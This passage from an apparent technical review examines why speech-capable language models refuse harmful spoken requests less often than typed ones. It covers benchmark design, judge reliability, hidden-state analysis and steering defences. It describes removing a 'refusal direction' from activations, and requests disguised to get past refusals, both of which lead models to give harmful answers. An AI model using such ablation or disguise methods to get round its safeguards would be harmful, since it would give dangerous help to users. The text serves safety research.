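With a small set of requests, a gap of a few points can arise by chance. The averages that Peng and colleagues found across twelve models, 17.0% harmful answers for text and 21.5% for speech, provide a convenient example. Suppose a single model had these rates on their 246 requests. It would have given 42 harmful answers to text and 53 to speech, a difference of 11 requests. If the two rates came from independent sets of requests, the 95% margin of error for the difference would be

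$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.170 \times 0.830 + 0.215 \times 0.785}{246}} \approx 0.070,$$

or about 7 points. The measured gap of 4.5 points would then be compatible with a true gap anywhere between −2.5 and 11.5.

This calculation leaves out the fact that each request appears in both media. Some requests are easier to refuse than others, and comparing the two versions of each request removes that variation. McNemar's test does this by using only the requests whose outcome changes with the medium. Suppose 13 requests got a harmful answer only when spoken and 2 only when typed. If the medium made no difference, each of these 15 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur 0.7% of the time.

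If the split is 31 to 20, the difference is still 11 requests, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 16% of the time. Readers who see only the two totals cannot tell these cases apart.

Savoldi and colleagues' regression has a similar advantage because it gives every request and every speaker a separate baseline. Repeated sampling is not a substitute for more requests, since five answers to one question reveal little about other questions. Wang and colleagues used 8,708 requests in VoxSafeBench, enough to detect very small gaps. If half of these are in English, the unpaired margin of error for Kimi-Audio's 0.9-point English gap is about 0.4 points, so the gap is small but probably not due to chance.

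### Who decides what counts as a refusal

The simplest way to detect refusals is to search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". This works reasonably well for models with stock refusals, but it misses refusals that redirect the user without using these phrases, and it counts an answer that apologizes and then complies as a refusal. If a model refuses more conversationally when someone speaks to it, phrase matching will show a gap even though the model declines just as often.

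Language models handle such cases better, but how well they agree with people depends on the labels. Peng and colleagues had GPT-4o separate harmful answers from the rest, and it agreed almost perfectly with humans on 180 answers (a Cohen's kappa of 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Aloufi and colleagues had a model choose among four safety labels, and it matched a human annotator on only 68% of 50 answers, compared with 96% when it judged comprehension.

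Human annotators also disagree about borderline answers. In RedVox, their agreement was 0.65 on a similar scale, Gwet's AC1, when they sorted answers into safe, controversial and unsafe. It rose to 0.78 when the last two categories were merged. The judge, GPT-5.5, correctly identified only 57% of the answers that humans had labeled unsafe, though it rarely labeled the rest safe. Nearly all of its errors involved the controversial category.

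Even a judge that treats both media alike can distort the gap. Let $s$ be the share of harmful answers that the judge detects and $f$ the share of other answers that it wrongly calls harmful. If both are the same for text and speech, then

$$\text{measured gap} = (s - f) \times \text{true gap}.$$

With $s = 0.57$ and no false alarms, a true gap of 10 points in unsafe answers would appear as 5.7 points. If $s$ or $f$ differs between the media, the judge can create a gap where none exists. For example, the RedVox judge read a speech recognizer's transcript for spoken requests, and a transcription error could make a sensible answer look unrelated.

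Wang and colleagues compared their judge with two other language models and three people on tasks in which the danger lies in the speaker's voice or surroundings, and found substantial agreement (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.78). This result provides little evidence of how reliably the judge labels refusals of openly harmful requests, which are the basis of VoxSafeBench's refusal gaps.

### Voices, text that is hard to speak, and filters

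Most tests use synthetic speech, which is cheap and easy to control. Using it instead of human speech seems to have little effect on average results. When Peng and colleagues replaced their standard synthetic voice with recordings of six people reading some of the requests, the average harmful-answer rate went from 22.1% to 21.5%. Three other speech synthesizers gave averages between 21.9% and 22.8%.

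Individual models can be much more sensitive to the choice of voice. Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to 7.3% of requests in the standard voice and 7.2% in human recordings, but to 15.4% in both a male and a female synthetic American voice. Its rate for text was 6.9%, so its gap could be 0.4 or 8.5 points depending only on the synthetic voice. SALMONN's rate fell from 38.6% to 19.1% with a British accent, while Spirit LM's rose from 27.2% to 39.8%. A test with one voice, such as the safety test by Aloufi and colleagues, cannot detect this variation.

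A request's wording may also suit one medium better than the other, since a web address or a line of code is easy to read but awkward to say. Wang and colleagues removed or rewrote requests that were too long, ambiguous or hard to transcribe. They also discarded every recording in which a speech recognizer got more than 5% of the words wrong. These steps keep misheard requests from being mistaken for a gap in refusals. But the 5% cutoff removed 9.2% of the recordings in African English and 6.8% of those in Indian English, so the test gives less information about speakers whom speech systems already understand poorly.

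Filters outside the model can hide a gap. When Peng and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 to screen answers to plain spoken requests, the average harmful-answer rate dropped from 21.5% to 0.4%. With that filter, speech could be at most 0.4 points worse than text on average, however differently the models themselves responded to the two. Microsoft's Azure filter reduced the rate only to 12.6%. A filter that screened typed requests but not audio could create a gap that the model itself does not have.

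### Why RedVox finds a gap and VoxSafeBench mostly does not

The two benchmarks differ in at least six ways that could explain their results. Only two of these have been tested directly, both within RedVox.

| Difference | RedVox | VoxSafeBench | Evidence that it affects the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Includes Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral | Includes Kimi-Audio and MiMo-Audio | Tested |
| Languages | Five European languages | English and Chinese | Tested |
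| Spoken version | Speech with a typed follow-up | Speech alone | Indirect, from one older model |
| Requests | Harmful requests and stereotypes | Openly harmful requests | Conjecture |
| Borderline answers | Counted together with unsafe ones | No separate category | Conjecture |
| Voices | Human | Synthetic, checked for intelligibility | Indirect, with a small average effect |

The choice of models is probably the most important difference, because VoxSafeBench leaves out the two models with the steepest rise in RedVox, Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral. Aloufi and colleagues also found that Phi-4-Multimodal was less safe with audio than with text, using English requests and a synthetic voice, so the model's gap does not depend on RedVox's human voices or other languages.

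The results for Qwen3-Omni, the only model in both benchmarks, show little sign of a contradiction. In VoxSafeBench, its standard version failed to refuse about 2% of English requests, whether spoken or written. In RedVox, under 2% of its English answers were unsafe, although about 6% more were controversial. Running Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral on VoxSafeBench's requests, or Kimi-Audio and MiMo-Audio on RedVox's, would test directly whether the benchmarks conflict.

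Language explains part of the disagreement, since RedVox found a smaller gap in English than in most of its other languages, and about 60% of its entries are not in English. Weighting the language effects by each language's share of the entries gives an increase in odds of very roughly 1.9 times for English, compared with 2.6 times for all languages together.

VoxSafeBench supports the same conclusion. With varied synthetic voices, the refusal gap was larger in Chinese than in English for six of the seven model variants that accepted both text and speech. For Gemini 3 Flash, the gap was 4.4 points in Chinese and −2.2 in English. Most of the other differences were much smaller, so they are weak evidence individually.

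The typed follow-up may also widen the gap in RedVox. Savoldi and colleagues included it because models understand instructions less well when they come only as speech. With Qwen2-Audio, a typed addition increased harmful answers to speech much more than to text. But that addition asked for detailed steps, while most RedVox follow-ups ask for less, and nobody appears to have tested the RedVox requests with speech alone.

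RedVox shows how much of its gap comes from adding any audio at all. Adding six seconds of silence to a typed request multiplied the odds of an unsafe or controversial answer by about 1.7, and speaking the harmful part multiplied them by about another 1.5. Roughly half of the rise therefore occurred without any harmful speech. Models in RedVox may refuse less often because audio of any kind disrupts them, rather than because they fail to recognize harm in spoken words. This does not explain the disagreement with VoxSafeBench, which also compares speech with text that has no audio attached.

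The severity of the requests could plausibly affect the size of the gap, but the evidence is thin. When a model refuses nearly every request in text, as most did in VoxSafeBench, making it slightly less likely to refuse may change few outcomes. The same change could lead it to answer many more borderline requests. For example, in Aloufi and colleagues' test, Phi-4-Multimodal refused 85% of the spoken requests it understood about violating privacy, but only 10% of those about controversial topics. In RedVox, the odds of an unsafe or controversial answer were about 1.7 times as high for requests about stereotypes as for safety requests. Savoldi and colleagues did not test whether the gap between text and speech was also larger for stereotypes.

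The counting rules add to this uncertainty. In RedVox, most models gave more controversial answers than unsafe ones, and the regression combines the two, so it cannot show whether speech leads to more clearly harmful help or mainly to more ambiguous answers. VoxSafeBench counts an informal deflection as a refusal if it contains no usable harmful content, and its test of openly harmful requests does not separately check whether the model understood the request. Some misunderstandings may therefore count as refusals and hide a gap, though the filter for intelligible speech should keep these cases rare.

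Human voices are a less likely explanation, because they barely changed the average in Peng and colleagues' test. Wang and colleagues also replaced synthetic speech with human recordings, but only for tasks in which the voice or background matters, and no average score changed by more than 3.2 points. In RedVox, most models gave non-native English speakers only slightly worse results than native speakers. GPT-Realtime-2 was the main exception, mostly because it misunderstood non-native speakers more often.

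### A minimum design for a fair comparison

A fair test uses the same model version, settings and words in both media. Each request should sound natural when spoken, and any rewording must appear in both versions. In the main comparison, the whole request should be either typed or spoken. A useful third condition is typed text with a silent recording, which separates the effect of speech from the effect of attaching any audio. If the product normally adds a typed instruction, researchers can also test that format but should report the results separately.

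The test should use requests that range from openly harmful to borderline, and report results for each group. It should also include some harmless requests to detect over-refusal. It needs several voices, including human ones and a range of accents. To check comprehension, researchers can ask the model in a separate session to repeat each recording, which works better than inferring comprehension from a refusal.

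The results should give the number of refusals, harmful answers, other harmless answers and misunderstandings for each medium, so that readers can calculate any of the gaps in the invented example. The judge should not know whether a request was spoken or typed, and people should check a sample of its labels from each medium. Researchers should turn off outside filters where possible, and otherwise present the result as a test of the whole product.

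The analysis should pair the two versions of each request and report how many outcomes changed in each direction. The number of requests needed depends on how often the outcome changes. An 80% chance of detecting a gap of 5 percentage points takes about 310 requests if the medium changes the outcome for 10% of them, and about 630 if it changes the outcome for 20%.

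## What the audio encoder passes to the language model

If a refusal gap remains in a fair test, the cause may be that the audio encoder and connector pass the language model vectors that differ from those of typed words. If these vectors have lost the details that distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one, developers need a better encoder or connector. If the vectors keep those details but shift the model's internal states too far from those that text produces, developers might correct the shift inside the language model.

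### Plots of hidden states

A hidden state is the vector that a language model computes for one token at one layer. Yang and colleagues compared these states for 350 harmful questions and 350 harmless ones. GPT-4 Turbo wrote a harmless counterpart to each harmful question, for example by asking how to prevent a crime instead of how to commit it. For each question, the researchers took the state of the last input token at the last layer, which the model uses to predict the first token of its answer. They plotted the states with t-SNE, which arranges long vectors on a flat surface so that close neighbors stay close.

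In Qwen-Audio, typed harmful and harmless questions formed distinguishable groups, but the spoken ones were mixed together. In Qwen2-Audio, spoken and typed questions shared one cluster. Within it, typed harmful questions were well separated from typed harmless ones, but only a narrow boundary divided spoken harmful questions from spoken harmless ones. The SALMONN models mixed harmful and harmless questions even in text, as expected from backbones without safety training.

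The plots match the harmful-answer rates, where Qwen-Audio also had a wider gap than Qwen2-Audio. But they are weak evidence about the cause. The last state at the last layer directly determines the first token of the answer, so the states have to differ if a model is about to refuse one question and answer another. Mixed states may therefore reflect the missing refusals rather than cause them. States from earlier layers would show more about what the encoder passed on.

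A t-SNE plot also loses most of the geometry, because it reduces Qwen2-Audio's 4,096-component vectors to two dimensions. Points that overlap on the plot may be easy to separate in the full space. The method stretches some distances and compresses others, so a boundary that looks narrow on the plot may not be narrow in the model. A better test would be to train a simple classifier on the vectors for some questions and check whether it can tell which new questions are harmful.

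Peng and colleagues made similar plots and found that Qwen2-Audio clearly separated harmful from harmless spoken requests. Their choice of harmless requests may explain why their result differed from that of Yang and colleagues. GPT-4o had produced the harmless requests by rewriting harmful ones so freely that the subject could change, for example from a weapon to a school science project. A model can separate such requests by topic alone. In the test by Yang and colleagues, the subject often stayed the same, and a single word such as "prevent" could be all that distinguished a harmless request from a harmful one.

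In the plot, LLaMA-Omni's spoken requests fell into one cluster whether or not they were harmful, while its harmful and harmless typed requests stayed apart. Much of the spoken content must still have reached the language model, because LLaMA-Omni gave harmful answers to 58.9% of the spoken requests, which it could hardly have done without picking up what was requested. In general, lost information is unlikely to be the cause when a model stops refusing and gives harmful answers, though it is a more likely cause when the answers are irrelevant.

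### Typed requests with silence or noise

Researchers can rule out mishearing by leaving the harmful request in text and adding a recording without speech. Yang and colleagues did this with three kinds of sound: silence, random noise with the same mean and variance as their speech recordings, and random noise from a standard normal distribution. Each recording lasted 2 to 14 seconds.

Qwen-Audio's harmful-answer rate, counted by question, was 19.71% without audio. Adding audio changed it by up to 32.58 percentage points, so the highest rate must have been about 52.3%. This is the most extreme of 21 combinations of sound and length, and the typical effect on a single attempt was probably much smaller. Silence also affected Qwen2-Audio but made little difference to the SALMONN models, whereas random noise affected all four models.

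In RedVox, Savoldi and colleagues found the same tendency in most open models. They report a rise of up to 20% for Voxtral. This probably means percentage points, because they describe a similar "+15%" as absolute and mark relative changes with a separate symbol.

The presence of audio mattered more than what it contained. Across all eight models, background noise multiplied the odds of an unsafe or controversial answer by 1.5 to 1.6, slightly less than silence did. If the audio were simply interfering with how the models processed the text, noise should have raised the odds more than silence.

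Noise raised the odds 2.7 times as much when the typed request was in Spanish as when it was in English, and silence raised them 1.9 times as much. The Spanish sample was small, but pronunciation cannot explain the result because the Spanish and English requests came with the same kinds of sound. Refusals in Spanish may be less firmly learned and therefore easier to disrupt.

One likely mechanism is attention, through which a language model uses earlier tokens to compute the state of each new one. Audio vectors placed before a typed request can therefore change the states of the typed words. Plots by Yang and colleagues fit this account. When they added audio noise to a typed question, its average hidden state moved to a different region. In the SALMONN models, the states moved gradually as the silence got longer, whereas in the two Qwen models each length of silence moved them to a different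 region.

The sound itself may also trigger habits the model learned in training, if its audio training consisted mostly of tasks such as transcription, where it never had to refuse. Neither experiment included a control with meaningless typed text of similar length, so part of the effect may come from irrelevant input of any kind.

The presence of audio does not explain the widest gaps, however. Peng and colleagues attached one second of silence to every typed request for the six models they tested that require audio input, including LLaMA-Omni and VITA-1.0. The text results for these two models therefore already include some effect of silence, yet the models still gave harmful answers 49 and 29 points more often, respectively, when the request was spoken. A longer silence might have raised the text rates further, but the speech itself probably matters most in these two models.

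Images can shift a model's hidden states in a way that obscures the difference between safe and unsafe content without removing it. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) used a refusal direction found with text alone to measure how strongly safe and unsafe pictures moved the hidden states of three models toward refusal. The two kinds of picture were barely distinguishable, because a component common to all images dominated the states. Subtracting the average state produced by randomly colored images without any content made safe and unsafe pictures easier to separate in all three models.

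The models had thus kept the information needed to recognize unsafe images. But in one of them, Gemma 3, the common component pushed even safe images toward refusal, the opposite of what a positive refusal gap would require. A shift caused by a new medium can lead to over-refusal as well as lost refusals. The experiments covered only images and video, so they are only an analogy for speech. The equivalent test for speech would subtract the average state that silence or noise produces.

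### How much a shift could change refusals

The limit that Chen and colleagues place on the difference between text and speech follows from a short argument. Let $f(z)$ be the probability that the model refuses when its internal state is $z$. The refusal rate for text is the average of $f$ over the states that typed requests produce, and the refusal rate for speech is its average over the states that spoken requests produce. Since $f$ always lies between 0 and 1, the two averages cannot differ by more than the total variation distance between the two distributions of states. This distance is the largest difference in probability that the distributions give to any set of states. Pinsker's inequality then limits it in terms of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

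$$|r(\text{text}) - r(\text{speech})| \le \mathrm{TV}(P_{\text{speech}}, P_{\text{text}}) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{speech}} \,\|\, P_{\text{text}})}.$$

As before, a divergence of 0.02 limits the difference to 10 percentage points, while a divergence of 2 sets no limit. Another standard inequality, $\mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{1 - e^{-\mathrm{KL}}}$, gives a limit of 93 points for a divergence of 2, which is hardly more useful.

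To estimate the divergence, Chen and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a hidden state came from speech or text, then averaged its log odds for "speech" over the states that did come from speech. An estimate of 0.02 means the classifier performed near chance. An estimate of 3.4 corresponds to odds of about 30 to 1 that the state came from speech.

Their published estimates are for three sets of requests, here called A, B and C, that attackers had disguised to get past refusals. The table compares the limits these estimates imply with the differences Chen and colleagues measured in the harmfulness of the answers, on a scale from 0 to 100. The theorem applies to any score with a fixed range, including this one. In every row, the answers to speech were less harmful.

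| Model | Requests | Estimated KL divergence | Largest difference allowed | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Set A | 0.02 | 10 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Set B | 0.22 | 33 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Set C | 3.33 | No limit | 26 |
| InteractiveOmni | Set A | 3.40 | No limit | 48 |
| InteractiveOmni | Set B | 3.13 | No limit | 61 |
| InteractiveOmni | Set C | 3.37 | No limit | 47 |

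The results agree with the theorem, though only the first two rows could have contradicted it. For plain requests, Chen and colleagues report only that the divergence can fall below 2, which guarantees very little.

They did, however, test five models on 100 plain requests and search the answers for refusal phrases. On average, the models refused 90% of typed requests and 74% of spoken ones, a gap of 16 points. The gap ranged from 12 points for InteractiveOmni to 18 for two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni. The average harmfulness score rose only from 4 to 5 out of 100. Harmless answers therefore replaced most of the missing refusals. These may include misunderstandings and polite deflections that contain none of the refusal phrases. Such deflections would also explain why Qwen3-Omni had a gap of 15 points here but almost none in VoxSafeBench, which counts deflections as refusals.

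Solving the inequality for the divergence shows that a gap of $g$ requires a divergence of at least $2g^2$. The 18-point gap for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B therefore requires only $2 \times 0.18^2 \approx 0.065$. At that level it would be very hard for a classifier to distinguish speech from text. Speech and text states that look identical on a plot could still differ enough to produce the 18-point gap.

A large divergence does not imply a large gap either. InteractiveOmni had the smallest refusal gap of the five models, even though its estimated divergences on disguised requests were all above 3. Its states may differ mostly in ways that don't affect refusal, such as a general marker of speech.

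The guarantee also assumes that the answer depends only on the state $z$, which may not be true of a real model. The state of the last token at the last layer determines the first token of the answer, but for later tokens the model also attends to its stored states for the whole recording. A model could therefore begin its answers to speech and text the same way but continue them differently.

The estimates may also be too low. Before training the classifier, Chen and colleagues reduced each state to 15 dimensions to keep the estimates stable. This leaves out differences in the discarded dimensions, which can still affect the answer. The classifier was linear, so it can miss more complicated differences.

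Finally, the theorem compares whole groups of requests. A model could refuse 90% of requests in both speech and writing and still refuse different ones in each.

Close alignment between speech and text carries over a model's weaknesses along with its refusals. Chen and colleagues call this the "alignment curse". Suppose the divergence is 0.02. A model that gives harmful answers to 4% of plain typed requests can then give them to at most 14% of the spoken versions, but disguised requests that get harmful answers 80% of the time when typed will still get them at least 70% of the time when spoken. Closing the gap therefore makes speech only about as safe as text. InteractiveOmni resisted disguised requests better in speech, but probably because it represented the spoken versions poorly, and better speech understanding could remove that protection.

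### Discrete tokens and continuous features

Peng and colleagues argue that discrete tokens preserve refusals better than continuous features. They rely mainly on GLM-4-Voice, whose spoken and typed requests also overlapped in their plots. Readers can use their other results to check whether differences in comprehension, age or training could explain the pattern instead.

The table lists the ten open models and their reported backbones. The comprehension test has 455 spoken multiple-choice questions with four options each, so guessing would give 25% correct answers. The gap is the harmful-answer rate for speech minus the rate for text.

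| Model | Audio input | Text backbone | Correct answers to spoken questions (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechGPT | Discrete | LLaMA-13B (elsewhere Vicuna-7B) | 3.3 | −9.1 |
| Spirit LM | Discrete | Llama-2-7B | 9.7 | −28.9 |
| GLM-4-Voice | Discrete | GLM-4-9B-Base | 52.5 | 0.8 (or 7.7) |
| SALMONN-13B | Continuous | Vicuna-13B | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| LLaMA-Omni | Continuous | LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 27.3 | 49.3 |
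| VITA-1.0 | Continuous | Mixtral-8x7B-v0.1 | 29.9 | 28.9 |
| Freeze-Omni | Continuous | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 30.8 | 3.2 |
| DiVA | Continuous | LLaMA-3-8B | 36.0 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Continuous | Qwen-7B | 44.2 | 0.4 |
| VITA-1.5 | Continuous | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 71.2 | 2.0 |

On a simple average, the models with discrete tokens gave harmful answers about 12 points less often to speech than to text, and the models with continuous features about 12 points more often. Most of this difference disappears after accounting for how well the models understood speech. SpeechGPT and Spirit LM answered fewer than 10% of the spoken questions correctly, so their lower rates of harmful answers to speech are probably accidental. SALMONN-13B did just as badly on the spoken questions. Excluding these three leaves one model with discrete tokens, GLM-4-Voice, and six with continuous features. GLM-4-Voice's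 gap is unremarkable beside those of the other six, whose median is 2.8 points.

A model's age explains little of its refusal gap by itself. Qwen2-Audio came out a few months before GLM-4-Voice and has an equally small gap. Comparing the two versions of VITA is more informative because both use continuous features from the same type of encoder. The gap nearly closed from VITA-1.0 to VITA-1.5, while the share of correct answers more than doubled. The developers also changed the backbone, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. However, they evidently did not need discrete tokens to nearly close the gap.

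Training is the most serious confounder. None of the three models with discrete tokens started from a backbone with safety training, so their results cannot show whether discrete tokens preserve its effects. GLM-4-Voice must have learned to refuse during later training. Peng and colleagues credit its result to discrete tokens combined with training on interleaved speech and text. Spirit LM also had both, but it understood speech too poorly to be a second test.

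The test procedure also differed between the groups. Five of the seven models with continuous features received a second of silence with each typed request, while the models with discrete tokens received text alone. If the silence raised the text rates, it made the gaps of those five models look smaller than they were, which would weaken the case for continuous features.

LLaMA-Omni and DiVA provide the strongest evidence against the form of the input as the main cause. Both feed continuous features from the same encoder, Whisper-large-v3, into a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters, yet their gaps are 49.3 and 2.4 points, respectively. LLaMA-Omni's connector joins neighboring frames and passes them through a linear projection, while DiVA's is a Q-Former with 32 queries. Their training also differs, since DiVA's developers trained it to imitate a text model's behavior on speech. To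 separate these influences, researchers would have to train the same backbone on the same recordings several times, changing only the connector, the training method or the form of the audio input each time.

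## How refusal works inside the language model when the request is spoken

Once the encoded speech reaches the language model, the model either refuses or answers. Researchers study what determines the outcome by changing the model's hidden states and checking whether the refusal disappears. They developed this method on text models and later applied it to spoken requests.

### Finding a refusal direction and testing it

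Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, gave 13 chat models 128 harmful and 128 harmless written instructions. They recorded the hidden states at the tokens between the end of the instruction and the start of the answer. At each layer they averaged the states for the harmful instructions ($\mu_H$) and for the harmless ones ($\mu_B$) and subtracted:

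$$\mathbf{r} = \mu_H - \mu_B.$$

Averaging mostly cancels out details that vary between instructions, such as length, leaving a vector that points from typical harmless states toward typical harmful ones. This vector is called a refusal direction if changing the states along it changes whether the model refuses.

To test this, Arditi and colleagues removed the direction. If $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is $\mathbf{r}$ scaled to length 1, a hidden state $\mathbf{x}$ becomes

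$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - (\mathbf{x} \cdot \hat{\mathbf{r}})\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}.$$

In a made-up two-dimensional example, removing the direction (1, 0) from the state (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). When $\mathbf{r}$ was removed in this way at every layer, the models refused far fewer harmful instructions. Adding $\mathbf{r}$ to the states for harmless instructions made the models refuse them more often, and one model declined to list the benefits of yoga. Removing the direction tests whether a model needs it to refuse, and adding it tests whether it is enough to cause a refusal.

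A single direction captures only part of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal and found that the directions differed. Safety refusals resembled each other more than they resembled refusals of tasks the model could not do. Steering along any of these directions had similar effects on refusal and over-refusal, but removing directions left some components of refusal in place.

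### The refusal margin

A count of refusals registers a change only when an answer flips. The refusal margin also registers smaller changes. Foo and Lee calculate it from the model's raw scores $z_t$ for each possible first token $t$ of the answer. They use a list $R$ of tokens that typically open a refusal, such as "I" and "Sorry", and a list $C$ of tokens that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure" and "Here":

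$$G = \log \sum_{t \in R} e^{z_t} - \log \sum_{t \in C} e^{z_t} = \log \frac{P(R)}{P(C)}.$$

The margin is the logarithm of the odds that the answer opens with a refusal token rather than a compliance token. At zero, the two are equally likely. Qwen2.5-Omni's average margin on spoken harmful requests was 6.85, which corresponds to odds of about 940 to 1 in favor of a refusal. Each drop of 1 in the margin divides the odds by about 2.7.

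### Recognizing harm and deciding to refuse

A model can recognize that a request is harmful and still answer it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared hidden states at two places in written prompts. At the last token of the user's instruction, harmful requests clustered together even if the model went on to answer them. At the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the markers after the instruction, the states clustered by whether the model would refuse or answer, and harmful requests that it answered were close to harmless ones.

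Zhao and colleagues then asked the models whether a request could cause harm and had them answer "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, steering along a direction taken from the end of the instruction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction could make the models refuse the same requests, but it mostly did not change their "No" answers.

These were text models, but speech models may also separate recognizing harm from refusing. In VoxSafeBench, speech changed how often Kimi-Audio and MiMo-Audio labeled requests unsafe, but barely changed how often they refused. Foo and Lee's results may be weak evidence of how well a model recognizes harm in speech, because they took their measurements at the last position of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found the decision to refuse.

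### Removing the direction during spoken requests

Foo and Lee converted 588 harmful requests from three text benchmarks to speech with a single synthetic voice. They paired each with a harmless request from the same field. For example, they paired a request to write malware with one about how security teams contain it. In the main test, they fitted the directions on ten categories of harm and measured the effect on 238 pairs from four other categories.

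They removed the direction from one layer at a time, rather than from all layers as Arditi and colleagues had done, to see where the margin depended on it. They also rescaled each state to its original length. For the connector, which has no position comparable to the end of a written prompt, they averaged the vectors over each recording. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Omni, whose language model has 28 layers.

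| What Foo and Lee removed | Change in refusal margin |
|---|---|
| Direction at the connector | −0.013 |
| 16 dimensions at the connector | −0.14 |
| Direction at layer 8 | −0.10 |
| Direction at layer 14 | −2.51 |
| Direction at layer 16 | −7.10 |
| Direction at layer 17 | −9.19 |
| Direction at layer 20 | −5.43 |
| Entire encoder output (16 recordings only) | −4.7 |

The average margin fell by 7.10, from 6.85 to −0.25. This divides the odds that the model opens with a refusal by about 1,200, leaving them close to even. Removing random directions changed the margin by at most 0.02. When Foo and Lee restored only each request's original position along the layer-16 direction, a single number per request, they recovered 95% of the lost margin.

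Silencing the encoder lowered the margin by 4.7, so the audio matters despite the tiny effect at the connector. All the information the language model receives about a spoken request passes through the connector. The effect there may be tiny because the signs of harm are spread over many dimensions, or because they sit in the few frames that contain a telling word and are diluted by averaging over the whole recording.

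Silencing the encoder lowered the margin less than removing the layer-16 direction did, possibly because "I" counts as a refusal token. A model that receives no speech may also begin its reply with "I", for example "I didn't hear anything."

The direction is largely the same for speech and text. Foo and Lee fitted a second direction on typed versions of the requests, using only the language model. Removing this text direction while the model processed speech had 99% of the effect of removing the speech direction. On typed requests, the speech direction had 73% of the effect of the text direction. The two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.76.

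Shared wording does not fully explain the overlap. On 47 spoken paraphrases that shared few words with the originals, removing the direction still had 75% of its usual effect. Even so, the model may form something like an internal transcript and refuse based on it.

### Readable information that the model does not use

At layer 8 of Qwen2.5-Omni, a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher along the direction than a randomly chosen harmless one at least 99.7% of the time. But removing the direction at that layer changes the margin by only 0.10, about one seventieth of the effect at layer 16.

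Later layers may use other parts of the state, or they may rebuild what the removal deleted. To test for rebuilding, Foo and Lee removed the directions at layers 8 to 15 at once, and the margin dropped by 6.01. But layer 15 has a large effect by itself, so the test does not show whether rebuilding occurs.

A classifier that detects harm in a model's hidden states therefore shows only that the information is present. Speech models answer ordinary questions less accurately when the questions are spoken, and *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) similarly argues that researchers should study how the late layers form an answer as well as how closely speech and text states align.

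### The other four models

Removing a direction inside the language model had a large effect in all five models. Doing the same at the connector had a small effect in the four models for which Foo and Lee give a figure.

| Model | Layer | Average margin before removal | Change at this layer | Change at the connector | Refusals that became harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 16 | 6.85 | −7.10 | −0.013 | 75% |
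| Voxtral | 18 | 4.08 | −5.56 | −0.004 | 49% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 20 | 2.97 | −4.22 | Not given | 24% |
| Ultravox | 20 | 13.12 | −7.69 | +0.40 | 10% |
| DeSTA2.5 | 20 | 8.18 | −6.03 | −0.07 | 0% |

The margin is only loosely tied to the full answer, as the last column shows. It fell by similar amounts in DeSTA2.5 and Qwen2.5-Omni, but three quarters of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals turned into harmful answers and none of DeSTA2.5's did. Part of the reason may be that DeSTA2.5 and Ultravox started with higher margins. Subtracting the change leaves them at about 2 and 5, which still favors refusal. This is only a rough check, because the starting margins and the changes come from separate runs.

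The figure for Audio Flamingo 3 is not comparable with the others because Foo and Lee fitted and tested its direction on the same 41 requests. They left out a sixth model, LLaMA-Omni, because it refused almost nothing to begin with.

### How much the result depends on the test

The drop of 7.10 in Qwen2.5-Omni partly reflects how the requests were phrased. The harmful requests were natural commands, while the harmless ones came from templates, so the direction also captures the difference between the two styles. When Foo and Lee refitted the direction with naturally phrased harmless requests, the drop at layer 16 shrank to 1.79, a quarter of its size. That still cuts the odds that a response opens with a refusal to about a sixth, and is far larger than the drop of 0.03 at layer 8.

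A control experiment makes the smaller figure harder to interpret. Foo and Lee fitted directions that separated two groups of harmless requests, so the groups did not differ in harm. Over eight splits, removing the direction changed the margin by 0.47 on average and by 1.89 at most. Removing a direction unrelated to harm can therefore change the margin as much as removing the natural-prompt direction did. Foo and Lee therefore describe their direction as linked to refusal rather than as a pure measure of harmfulness.

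The contrast between layer 16 and the connector held up with three other synthetic voices, but human speech was not tested. In a check of how well the first token predicts the full answer in Qwen2.5-Omni, the sign of the margin matched the judges' labels for 81% of 180 answers. Agreement was 97% when the margin was more than 3 away from zero, but only 70% for harmful requests after removal, when most margins were close to zero.

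### SARSteer, a defense that adds a refusal vector

If a direction controls refusal, developers could shift a model's activations along it to make the model refuse more spoken requests. Lin and colleagues tried this with SARSteer, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They used the FigStep questions from the test by Yang and colleagues, read by a synthetic voice and paired with the same typed call for detailed steps. A language model rewrote each question as a similarly worded harmless one. For instance, a question about making a fake bank statement became one about obtaining an official statement. Lin and colleagues computed the steering vectors from 100 of these pairs and tested them on the other 250.

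Two vectors computed from speech were meant to lower the rate of harmful answers but raised it. The first was the model's average internal state for harmless spoken requests minus its average for harmful ones. Adding it raised Qwen2-Audio's rate from 51.6% to 84.0%. The second was the average for harmful requests that the model had refused minus the average for those it had answered, and adding it raised the rate to 90.8%. In Kimi-Audio, the first vector raised the rate from 15.6% to 72.4%, and the second raised it to 30.7%.

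SARSteer computes its vector from a written refusal. It compares the states for a harmful spoken request with and without the typed sentence "I cannot assist with that." and averages the difference over 100 requests to get $\mathbf{v}$. To limit over-refusal, it then finds the ten directions along which the states for harmless spoken requests vary most and removes them from $\mathbf{v}$. If these directions form the columns of a matrix $U$, the final vector is

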